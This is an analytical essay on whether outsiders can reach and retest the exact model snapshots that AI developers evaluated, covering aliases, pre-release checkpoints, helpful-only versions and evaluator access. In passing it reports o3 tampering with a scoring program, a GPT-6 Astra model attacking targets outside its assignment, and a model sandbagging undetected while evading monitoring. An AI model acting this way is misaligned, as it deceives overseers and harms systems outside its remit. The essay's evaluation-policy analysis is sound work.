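# Access to the exact model snapshots that developers evaluated

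## What it means to test the same model

AI companies that release large language models usually publish a system card with each one, which reports how the model did in safety and capability tests and what safeguards the company uses with it. Regulators, researchers and firms that build on the models use those results as evidence about the product available to them. But each result comes from one version of a model in one particular setup. A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, identified well enough that someone can tie a particular result to it. The problem of access to evaluated snapshots is whether people outside the company can get the version that was tested and rerun the test.

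Outsiders currently mostly cannot tell whether they have reached the version a developer evaluated. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents and APIs of nine companies that serve their own models. (An API is the interface through which outsiders send requests to a model running on the developer's or a host's machines.) Seven of the nine published quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated, and Abraham and Bucknall counted that as partial because some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest scores across several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one in the evaluation. A single rater did the scoring, so some scores might change slightly with another rater. The finding that no company offered such a check is more reliable, because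 the researchers looked for counterexamples and found only near misses.

### From a training run to a public name

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns input into output. As training changes the weights, the developer saves copies called checkpoints.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic pretrained the model on a mix of internet text, other datasets and machine-generated data, then trained it further to be an assistant that behaves in line with the company's written values. Anthropic saved checkpoints, which it calls "snapshots", at various points. It also made a helpful-only version, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Helpful-only versions are one kind of pre-mitigation version, which developers test before adding some or all of the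 safety training, filters and other safeguards.

Late in training, the developer chooses one checkpoint as the release candidate, the version it intends to ship. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tests several checkpoints during training and bases its final risk judgement on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. A one-line conclusion in a system card can therefore rest on tests of several sets of weights, only one of which the public will use.

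The public also uses more than a model's weights. The company loads the weights onto servers and adds a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, settings for how randomly the model picks its next word, and perhaps tools such as web search. The configuration is all of this together, including the weights, the serving software and the hardware.

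Anthropic offers the same September weights in two configurations with different names. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available to vetted users. When a classifier on Fable 5.1 blocks a request, it can pass the turn to a different model. In Anthropic's own test of this setup, cyber requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Claude Opus 5, so a single Fable 5.1 conversation can draw on three sets of weights. Anthropic also uses the name "Mythos 5.1" for more than one configuration within the card, describing it in one place as having no safeguards and in another running it with every safety classifier except the cyber ones.

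The last step is the name that an outsider types into a request. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point to a new version. Others are pinned, which means the provider commits to keeping them on the same model. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, requests to the alias `gpt-5.6` go to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Pinned names often, but not always, include a date. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, an undated documentation page, explains that `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated version, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is pinned.

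Outside researchers can confuse aliases with pinned versions. *MC-CXR* (2026), a chest X-ray benchmark, used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in May 2026 and lists all three model names as aliases. According to Anthropic, one of them, `claude-opus-4-7`, is a pinned version. The API responses could not have settled the question, because none of the three APIs returned a fixed identifier for the version that produced the response.

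OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the card does not specify which dated version produced the published results.

### Resolution, stability and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, give this problem a small formal vocabulary. They start from an identifier *i*, such as a model name, and a context *c*, the circumstances of a particular request: its date, the user, the region, the account tier, the server that handles it. A resolution *r* is a mapping that takes the identifier, in that context, to a configuration *s*:

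*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s*

If the name cannot be resolved, the value is ⊥. The resolution is stable for *i* over a range of contexts *C*, such as all users in all countries over the next year, if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. Stability depends on the range. A name may be stable for one customer over an afternoon but unstable across two continents that same afternoon, if the provider is testing a new filter in one of them.

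A claim about the system called *i* is bound, for use in *C*, if the resolution is stable over *C* and is not ⊥. This means a later party can recover the configuration that the claim was about. The second condition is needed because a name that resolves to nothing throughout *C* also passes the stability test, since its result never changes.

An unbound claim is not necessarily false. Ristea and Mavroudis split any published result into two assertions. The first is that some configuration was evaluated and showed the property. The second is that later requests under the model's name reach that configuration, which can stop being true without notice even if the developer was right about the first.

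Formally, stability requires the *same* configuration throughout, but Ristea and Mavroudis describe failure as a name leading to "materially different" configurations, and they offer no test of what is material. If any change counts, a new batch of server chips would break the link between a model and every earlier claim about it. I think only the looser reading could work, but it requires someone to judge which changes matter, and the provider is best placed to do that because only the provider can see them.

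Ordinary software mostly avoids this difficulty by using hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Two people who each have a copy of a program can compare hashes to check whether their copies are identical, even if the publisher has since changed its website. Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, has several kinds of reference, some more fixed than others. A commit hash always refers to the same content, a tag is supposed to stay put but someone can move it, and a branch name is designed to move.

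Like the tag, a pinned model name is at best stable because someone has promised to keep it so. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name. But the same page lists the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic as infrastructure that can change and occasionally alters behaviour slightly. Ristea and Mavroudis count all of these as parts of the configuration, so by their definition Anthropic's firm promise covers little more than the weights. In its *GPT-6 Astra* documentation, OpenAI promises that snapshots keep "performance and behavior" consistent, but the only name it lists is the undated `gpt-6-astra`. Outsiders cannot check either company's promise by inspecting a file. OpenAI did supply one detailed backend label for older models, but when Ristea and Mavroudis tracked it, it kept changing even under dated names.

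Hosted models could have identifiers closer to a hash. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each deployment by a hash of its content and keeps old deployments available. They take this as proof that the missing link is feasible. It is good evidence, but a remote user must still trust the host to run the file whose hash it displays.

### An invented example: 98% and 91%

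Suppose a developer's system card reports that a model called M-1 refused 98% of harmful requests. Eight months later, a university group sends harmful requests to M-1 through the public API and finds that it refuses 91%, a gap too wide to be due to chance.

The developer's claim may have been wrong because somebody miscounted or the grading program scored evasive half-answers as refusals. The methods may also have differed. The university group may have written its requests in six languages while the developer used only English, or the developer may have tested with a system prompt and the group without one. Or M-1 itself may have changed because the provider pointed the name to newer weights, or relaxed a classifier after customers complained that it blocked harmless questions.

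Each of these explanations would produce the same 91%, so the group cannot tell which is correct with the information it has. Sending more requests would make the 91% estimate more precise but would not help the group choose between them. If the model name had always referred to the same snapshot, the group could have ruled out the third explanation. A failed replication would then have meant that the claim was wrong or the method was different, and researchers know how to debate both possibilities.

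If the group had the tested configuration, it would first run its own test on it. If the result is 98%, the system has changed since the developer's evaluation. If it is 91%, the system probably hasn't changed, and the group would next run the developer's test on the same configuration. A result of 98% on that test means that the two methods measure different things, while 91% means that the published number was wrong. A faulty grader would repeat its error and produce the same 98%, so someone should also read the transcripts. These checks require the tested version to be either still in service or in escrow, meaning that someone keeps a copy under agreed conditions for later examination.

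Even a matching result of 98% would not have shown that the group tested the same model, because a stricter filter could have offset more compliant weights.

The system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an idea of how much the set-up matters. Anthropic reports that the model responded harmlessly to 96.34% of harmful single-message requests on the API with no system prompt, and to 98.54% on its consumer site, claude.ai, with a near-final version of the site's system prompt. The system prompt may not account for the whole difference, because the API figure pools runs with and without extended reasoning, while the site always uses it. Neither figure includes the effect of the real-time monitoring that Anthropic applies in production, so someone who tests the live product is testing a third configuration, which the card's table doesn't cover.

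### Same weights, same configuration, deep access

People who ask for "access to the model" may want any of three things, and having one does not bring the others.

Having the same weights means holding or querying the same learned numbers, which is enough to answer some questions about what a model could do if its filters failed, but not to rerun the refusal test above. Abraham and Bucknall note that the same GPT-5 model behaves differently on Microsoft's Azure service than on OpenAI's own API, because Azure by default applies content filtering that OpenAI's API does not have. Hosts may also quantize a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, in which case the weights are only roughly the same.

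Having the same configuration means that everything else matches too. An outsider testing refusals or a finished product needs the same configuration, and ordinary question-and-answer access is enough. Even identical weights can give varying outputs, because servers batch requests from different users. *LLM-42* (2026) and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explain that the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers.

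Depth of access is how much of a model's internals the tester can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access (sending queries and reading outputs), grey-box access (some view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words) and white-box access (a full view of the internals). Deeper access lets evaluators find things that sampling outputs would miss, but even full white-box access doesn't ensure that they are examining the same checkpoint the developer evaluated.

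The usual ranking of access levels can hide differences between model versions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) puts helpful-only models in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, alongside training data, source code and internal documents. That seems right to me but incomplete, because a helpful-only model is a different version of the model rather than a document about it, and an auditor who needs one may need only black-box access to it.

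### How the tested version goes out of reach

The tested version may be a checkpoint that the company never released. Anthropic, for example, tested attempts to get round Claude Opus 5's safeguards on an earlier checkpoint. The tested version may also lack the public product's safety training or filters, like the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic used to test for automated influence campaigns. The provider may have changed the system without changing its name, as DeepSeek did with `deepseek-chat`, which Abraham and Bucknall followed through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Or the company may retire the model, ending access to it after a deprecation notice. OpenAI will retire `gpt-5-2025-08-07` on 10 December 2026, according to an OpenAI notice that a customer quotes in the forum post *Clarification needed*.

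## Checkpoints tested before the final version

Some safety tests take longer than a developer is willing to leave a model unchanged. An automated benchmark may finish overnight, but red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful answers, can take weeks because the organisers have to recruit people, give them time to work and find someone to grade what they produce. By the time the results arrive, the developer has often trained a newer checkpoint that it would rather release.

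OpenAI ran some of its evaluations of o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on an older checkpoint than the one it released on 31 January 2025. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025), on 4 January the company put a version called o3-mini-near-final-checkpoint into an online arena run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, where users tried to get past the model's refusals. The arena results, a side-by-side comparison by red teamers and two persuasion tests with human participants all came from this older version. OpenAI ran its other evaluations on the final one.

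OpenAI divided the work in much the same way for o3 and o4-mini, which it released that April. According to their system card, it ran the tests that scale easily throughout training and finished with an automated sweep of the launch candidates. Red teamers looking for weaknesses in how the models handle images received several checkpoints of each model during the exercise, and OpenAI pooled their verdicts. In both cases, the tests that need people, which are the hardest to repeat, used versions that were never released to the public.

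The checkpoints at issue here all had ordinary safety training, unlike helpful-only versions.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's o3-mini card is one of the more explicit ones, since it names both checkpoints and identifies which results belong to each. A hasty reader can still confuse them, because OpenAI uses the plain name "o3-mini" for the launched checkpoint unless it notes an exception, and some exceptions appear only in the surrounding text. For example, it uses the label "o3-mini" for the red-team comparison and for the rate of successful attacks in the arena (3.6%, against 1.9% for o1), although both describe the near-final version. OpenAI took the comparison scores for GPT-4o and o1-mini from the latest live versions, and warns that they may differ slightly from the values it published when those models came out.

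xAI gives its readers less to go on. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company reports that it ran every evaluation on a "near-final release checkpoint". It does not identify that checkpoint or describe what changed afterwards. None of the numbers in the card therefore belongs for certain to the model that customers use, including the finding that the model complied with almost no harmful requests.

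These results can be sensitive to small changes. On MASK, a test of whether a model will lie under pressure, Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers 47% of the time with reasoning switched on. When xAI added a few sentences to the system prompt telling it to answer truthfully, the rate fell to 21%. The weights did not change, but the edit was also far less work than another round of training. The model card is inconsistent about whether the product has such an instruction. xAI writes in one place that it adopted the measure for Grok 4 Fast, and in another that the deployed system prompt includes no explicit instruction against deception.

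Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, including some with broad safety training, some helpful-only ones and the final release candidate. For agentic tests, in which the model works through a task in many steps, it sampled each snapshot several times. Testing the release candidate removes most of the doubt about whether the results apply to the released model, as long as the candidate is the version released and readers can tell which results came from it.

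Outsiders often cannot rerun a developer's test on the same snapshot. Anthropic usually reports the highest score across several versions of a model, which is a sensible way to find out whether a training run ever produced something dangerous. But an outsider who wants to rerun the test does not know which snapshot to ask for, and the released model may score lower than the published result even if no one made a mistake.

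Anthropic continued this approach with Claude Opus 5 in the second half of 2026. Abraham and Bucknall's survey suggests that Anthropic's competitors mostly disclose less.

### The argument that a result carries over

A developer that tests one checkpoint and releases another needs some reason to think the result still applies. OpenAI gives its reason for o3-mini in two sentences. The launched model has "small incremental post training improvements" over the near-final one, on the same base model, and OpenAI determined that its risk recommendations remained valid. (The base model is the network at the end of the first and largest stage of training, and post-training is everything after that.) Written out in full, the argument runs:

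1. Both checkpoints come from the same base model.
2. The developer made only small changes between them.
3. Those changes did not make the model better at the dangerous task.
4. So the result from the tested checkpoint holds for the released one.

OpenAI states the points about the base model and the size of the changes, but leaves the reader to infer the point about dangerous capability, which the conclusion depends on most.

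A shared base model is good evidence that two checkpoints know roughly the same things. It is weaker evidence about what they can do, at least for reasoning models, because OpenAI trains these to work through problems by large-scale reinforcement learning after the base model is built. It is weaker still as evidence about which requests they refuse. In OpenAI's tests of o3, the helpful-only version scored above 20% in every category of a set of questions on biological threats, while the launch candidates, because of their different post-training, consistently refused all the operational planning steps.

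After OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, readers of the system card noticed that it often scored worse than o1-preview, the version it was replacing. The chip analyst Dylan Patel asked what OpenAI had done to make the model worse. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version, and had run the preparedness evaluations, its tests for catastrophic risks, on an earlier checkpoint that did not follow instructions as well. The employee also wrote that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

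The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced this exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and objected strongly. The card was meant to check whether o1 had dangerous capabilities before its release. By roon's account, OpenAI had run part of that check on a weaker model, labelled the results as o1's and published them alongside the stronger model. Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which parts of the card described the released model, and had received no substantive answer two days later. His title overstates the evidence, since roon spoke only of some benchmarks and Mowshowitz himself was unsure which version several sections described, though that uncertainty was part of his complaint.

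Roon's two explanations were that progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards, and that the preparedness evaluations were meant to certify that models are not dangerous, not to show off what they can do. But testing an older checkpoint is a worse problem for certification than for advertising, where it would only undersell the product. A safety test has to avoid underestimating the model, and using a weaker checkpoint makes an underestimate more likely. Mowshowitz said he would be surprised if o1's true rating were High on OpenAI's scale, but he feared that the same shortcuts could one day let a model with High capabilities pass as Medium.

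Better instruction-following can matter a great deal in agentic tests. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do autonomously, also tested o1. (Mowshowitz assumed that this was the final version, but could not confirm it.) METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, such as the model failing to use its tools correctly. A model that makes fewer of these errors will complete more tasks even if it has learned nothing new about the subject. So a developer can accurately describe its changes as minor improvements in instruction-following even when they make the model a noticeably more capable agent.

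The remaining premise, that the dangerous capability did not grow, is easier to assess with a little notation. Let *s* be the tested checkpoint's score, *g* the gain from later training, and *T* the score at which the developer would treat the model as dangerous. The released model stays below the line if

*s* + *g* < *T*

If an earlier checkpoint scores far below the threshold, the developer can reasonably apply the result to the final version, because almost any plausible gain in score between the two would leave the conclusion unchanged. If the checkpoint scores just below the threshold, the developer needs to measure that gain, and describing the changes as small is not enough. OpenAI was close to the threshold for biology in April 2025, when it wrote that several evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It ran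 a final automated sweep on the launch candidates.

The value of *s* is itself probably too low. OpenAI warns in its cards that its evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting or more training might bring out more. If *e* is the capability that the testers failed to bring out, the condition becomes *s* + *e* + *g* < *T*. Carry-over arguments address only *g*. Mowshowitz made a related point about o1, that judging a model safe requires an upper bound on what it can do, while the tests give a lower bound.

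All of this concerns capability. For refusals and honesty, the developer would instead have to show that later training did not make the model less careful. Mowshowitz noted that the o1 checkpoint had regressed on StrongReject, a benchmark of known techniques for getting past refusals. He hoped the released version had recovered but could not tell.

A developer could strengthen the argument by running its automated tests on both checkpoints and publishing both sets of scores. If the scores barely changed, readers would have a decent reason to accept that the results of the slower human tests still apply to the final version, at least where the two kinds of test measure similar things. If the scores changed a lot, the developer would know which human tests to repeat.

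### Two releases that did not match their scores

The public has twice been able to compare a well-known score with the model that later came out under the same name.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tests AI systems on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test o3, which was not yet on sale. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples and about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. The same day, ARC Prize added a note to its post saying OpenAI had confirmed that the released version was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

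The new scores were much lower. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released o3 solved 41% of the tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At medium it returned answers for only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. If all seven had been correct, the score would still have been only 60%. At the high setting it returned 37 answers, and 82% of them were correct. ARC Prize left this result off the leaderboard because the tasks that came back first were also the ones the model was more likely to solve.

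ARC Prize lists five differences between the two versions. The released o3 was a different model, accepted images, had less computation for each answer, and was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI had also trained the December version on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training set, but had not trained the released one directly on the benchmark. Any of these differences might account for part of the drop. To separate them, someone would have to run the December version again with the released version's computation. Comparing results by reasoning setting would not separate them, because "low" and "medium" on the April model do not correspond to the two levels of computation used in December.

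Nobody had hidden anything, and ARC Prize had reported the training on its puzzles from the start. But for four months the public had to judge o3 by the December scores. Unlike with o1, the tested model was stronger than the released one, so outsiders can't assume that a pre-release version is weaker than the product and correct for it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes gpt-5-thinking-pro, which has the same weights as gpt-5-thinking but runs with a setting that uses extra computation in parallel on each answer. OpenAI judged that its safety results for gpt-5-thinking were "strong proxies" for the pro setting and did not rerun the tests. That may be right for refusals, although a system that makes several attempts at an answer has more chances to produce a bad one, and the effect would depend on how it chooses among them. The assumption is riskier for capability. In the December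 runs, extra computation raised o3's score by nearly twelve points with no change to the weights. That took 172 times as much computation, which is an extreme amount, and the effect of the pro setting may be far smaller.

The other mismatch involved Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. Meta's announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, cited a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" on LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Many users mistook it for the model they could download.

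LMArena responded in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that the entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It also changed its policies and added the public version of Maverick to the leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025), which cautions that the gaps between scores are often marginal.

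People found this mismatch quickly because Meta publishes Maverick's weights, so anyone could run the released model and see that it wrote differently. Both versions were ordinary chat models that would have shared most of their training. If tuning for style can move a model thirty places in a popularity ranking, a shared base model is little reason to expect two versions to score alike on any test that depends on how a model expresses itself.

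### Selecting the checkpoint that passes

Meta had also tested other versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, identified 27 private Meta models on the leaderboard in the month before the release. LMArena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the scores they liked, and it did not guarantee that the version on the leaderboard matched the one in the public API. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and enters its own models. The team used Cohere's entries to test the effect of multiple submissions on the live leaderboard.

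Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every variant is equally good. Each score is the model's true quality plus some random error, and the highest score probably has a lucky error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best score among 27 equal variants will be, on average, about two standard errors above the true value. A reader who sees only the winning score cannot correct for this without knowing how many variants were tested.

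The same reasoning applies to safety tests. Suppose a developer runs a set of tests on many checkpoints, uses the results to guide training and releases only a checkpoint that passes. The released model is then certain to pass, so passing is weaker evidence that it is safe. The model may have learned to behave well in the situations the tests cover while misbehaving in similar ones. A more capable model might recognise that it is being tested and behave well for that reason.

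The more flawed checkpoints a developer tests, the more likely it is that at least one passes by luck. Suppose that a checkpoint with a real flaw has a 10% chance of passing anyway. If the developer tests ten such checkpoints and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Checkpoints from a single training run resemble each other, so the true figure would probably lie between 10% and 65%.

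Having the released model is not enough for an outsider to tell which of these situations it came from. Rerunning the tests might expose a lucky pass that was due to random variation in the model's answers, but if the weights happen to suit those test cases, the model will pass again. New tests of the same kind would reveal more, because a model that has learned only specific cases should do worse on them. Even then, the outsider would not learn how many checkpoints failed before this one, or which tests the developer had used to steer the training.

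Anthropic staff who worked on the assessment of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 dispute that their process was this mechanical. Their red teamers changed their methods as they went, so there was no fixed set of tests for the model to learn. When training had drawn heavily on one evaluation, the team gave more weight to others, though it did not hold any evaluation back entirely until the end. They justified releasing the model by arguing that it was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, rather than by pointing to its good behaviour. Adaptive testing weakens the selection argument but, as one of them conceded, it mostly postpones the problem. If a team keeps training until its best red teamers find nothing, it has still selected for a model that passes their tests.

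The staff also reply that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point during training, and that they had watched earlier snapshots and hadn't seen this happen. This is a reasonable argument, and it makes the series of checkpoints evidence for safety. But checking it requires access to the earlier snapshots or to full records of how they behaved. An outsider who receives only the released model would have to rely on Anthropic's account.

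### Longer tests and older checkpoints

External evaluators do better work when they have more time before a release, but they are then likely to be testing an older version of the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* describes this tradeoff. With one to three weeks, evaluators can often find only the obvious weaknesses. They must rely on existing tools and usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. With longer access, they can build tests to suit the model and run them often enough for reliable statistics. But the EU code of practice's guideline for most models is 20 business days, and in that time the developer may change the model so much that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Longer tests also take up the developer's staff and can delay the launch. Developers have often given evaluators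 only a short time, such as the one week that external evaluators had for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini, according to OpenAI. It estimated that o3 could complete half of the tasks that would take a person about an hour and a half. It also caught o3 cheating in roughly 1% of its attempts. On one task, speeding up a piece of code, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring program in 5 of 24 runs.

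These two findings probably go out of date at different rates. The estimate of task length reflects skills that o3 built up over a long period of training, so a few more weeks of training would probably not reduce it much. The cheating rate reflects a habit, which further training could strengthen or weaken. OpenAI might even have trained o3 to cheat less after hearing from METR. That would be the best use of the result, but the published rate would then no longer describe the product. Early testing is valuable largely because it gives the developer time to fix what the testers find, so the results of a more useful test may go out of date sooner.

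A developer could make sure outsiders test the final version by freezing the model until they finish, but it would then have to hold back a finished product for weeks. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI used an approach that requires less delay, giving third-party assessors both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Evaluators can then spend the first weeks building and debugging their tests on an early version and rerun them on the candidate in the last few days. Readers benefit only if the evaluators rerun the tests and publish both results, and OpenAI's summary of METR's work mentions only earlier checkpoints. The method also suits automated tests much better than red-teaming, since people who spent three weeks attacking one version would need about as long to attack the next.

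## Versions tested without safety training or filters

Developers also test versions of a model without some of its safeguards, which they never intend to release. They want to know what the model could do for someone who got past those safeguards, either by tricking the public model or by stealing the weights and running them without the company's filters. Outsiders usually can't check the results, because releasing such a version to everyone would defeat the purpose of the safeguards.

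### What each version leaves out

Safety training changes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests, while filters work outside the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls these outer measures "system-level safeguards" and treats the model's own refusals as a separate layer.

A helpful-only version of a model has not been trained to refuse requests, so its weights differ from those of the public model. Testing it shows what the model could do if it never refused.

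A released model with its filters off has the same weights as the public one. The developer only changes a setting on its servers, and the model still refuses what it was trained to refuse. Testing it this way shows how well its safety training works without filters.

"Pre-mitigation" is a looser term that can refer to a helpful-only model, a checkpoint partway through safety training, or a finished model whose classifiers are not yet ready. A reader who sees only this label can't tell which safeguards were missing.

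Which version a tester needs depends on the question. Testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon requires a version that won't refuse, while a test of whether it oversteps its instructions needs the model's ordinary training intact. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the second kind of test on a pre-release GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assignment, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A helpful-only version would have been a poor choice for that test because its training differs in roughly the respect AISI was measuring.

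### Why a refusal hides the ability

Suppose a model attempts a fraction *a* of the tasks in a dangerous-capability test and refuses the rest. Suppose also that it would succeed at a fraction *k* of the tasks if it tried them all. If its refusals have nothing to do with how hard the tasks are, its expected score is

score = *a* × *k*

A model that refuses everything has *a* = 0 and scores zero whatever its *k*, so the score doesn't show whether it knows the subject. This is why testing the helpful-only o3 revealed knowledge of biological threats that the launch candidates' refusals hid.

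When a model refuses only some tasks, its results on the rest are less useful than they seem. If a model refuses 90 of 100 tasks and completes 4 of the other 10, a tester could estimate *k* at 40%, but with only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. The model also probably refuses the most dangerous tasks most often, so the ten it attempted would be among the less dangerous ones, and the tester would learn little about the tasks that matter.

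OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a model can do from claims about how well its safeguards work, and asks evaluators to report how many samples were spoiled by refusals. A low score on the public model could mean either that the model is weak or that its safeguards are strong. The difference matters if the safeguards break, because a low score that depended on refusals is then no reassurance. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a single attack on GPT-5.5 that drew out forbidden cyber content across all the malicious queries OpenAI had supplied.

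A helpful-only version solves the problem of refusals, but tests can still miss some of a model's ability. They may limit the model to too few tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). When AISI raised the limit on a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that, when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without being detected.

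For these reasons, a failure proves less than a success. But a success isn't conclusive either, because models sometimes exploit flaws in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore slightly overstates the case when it argues that a completed task "conclusively establishes" the capability. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, meaning that the model could complete tasks that take a person that long at the chosen success rate. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR reviewed the runs and stopped counting successes that exploited flaws in the test. An outsider needs the transcripts as well as the model version to know whether a success was real.

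The helpful-only version also only approximates the public model without refusals. The final stage of its training was different, so it may be better or worse than the public model at using tools or following a long plan. Anthropic partly addresses this by reporting the highest score across several versions.

### What developers report

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers' disclosures about how they drew out the strongest performance from their 2025 models. Anthropic reported using helpful-only variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI reported using them for GPT-5 "where relevant", but did not specify which tests in its system card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google described tools, repeated attempts and careful prompting, and the institute recorded no helpful-only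 version. It found nothing on the subject from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

A developer may have made a version without safety training or filters even if the model's documents don't mention one. Both xAI and Z.ai told the same institute that they had given outside testers a helpful-only or base model. But when the documents don't mention such a version, readers can't tell whether a reassuring capability score came from one.

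In 2026, Anthropic used helpful-only versions not only for weapons tests but also for the influence-campaign tests of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI took the other approach with GPT-6 Astra, according to the model's card. It ran its main benchmark of difficult conversations without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's underlying behaviour was good enough, and also tested attempts to trick the model without them. These results probably understate how safe the finished product is, since a classifier might block harmful responses that the model produces. They also don't show what Astra could do if it never refused.

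The configuration also varies between tests within the card. For its tests on users under 18, OpenAI left the special protections for that group in place. A reader who wants to compare the results with the product has to check each test's set-up.

Better safeguards also make a capability claim harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity after, among other things, the model built a complete attack that broke out of a browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI's safeguards for the public product have to stop people from using it to develop such attacks. If they work, an independent researcher who asks the public Astra to build one will get a refusal and won't learn whether OpenAI's account was right. It would be more worrying if a developer published only scores obtained with safeguards on, because outsiders would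 have no way to discover what the model could do without them until someone found a way around them.

### Which outsiders have had these versions

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When developers share more, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and the developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

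The Future of Life Institute gathered what it could about those terms for the 2025 models from published documents and a questionnaire to the companies. The table gives the most permissive version it recorded for any outside tester. The time for Anthropic's model comes from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

| Developer and model | Version shared | Longest access before release | Who controlled publication |
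|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pre-release snapshots | A week or less | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Helpful-only or base model | Over 2 weeks, up to 3 | OpenAI had to approve accounts of pre-release work |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preview version with filters off | Over 3 weeks, up to 5 | Google's staff rated the outputs and wrote internal reports |
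| xAI, Grok 4 | Helpful-only or base model | Over 5 weeks | Evaluators, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Helpful-only or base model | Not recorded | Evaluators, freely once the model was out |

The institute found no mention by Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba of outside testing. The entries for xAI and Z.ai come entirely from the companies' own answers. Neither xAI nor Google named its testers, but Z.ai named CAICT, a Chinese state research academy.

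"Helpful-only or base model" is a single category in these records, but the two are quite different to work with. A base model tends to continue a text rather than carry out a request, so a tester would have to do a lot of work before they could learn much from its failures.

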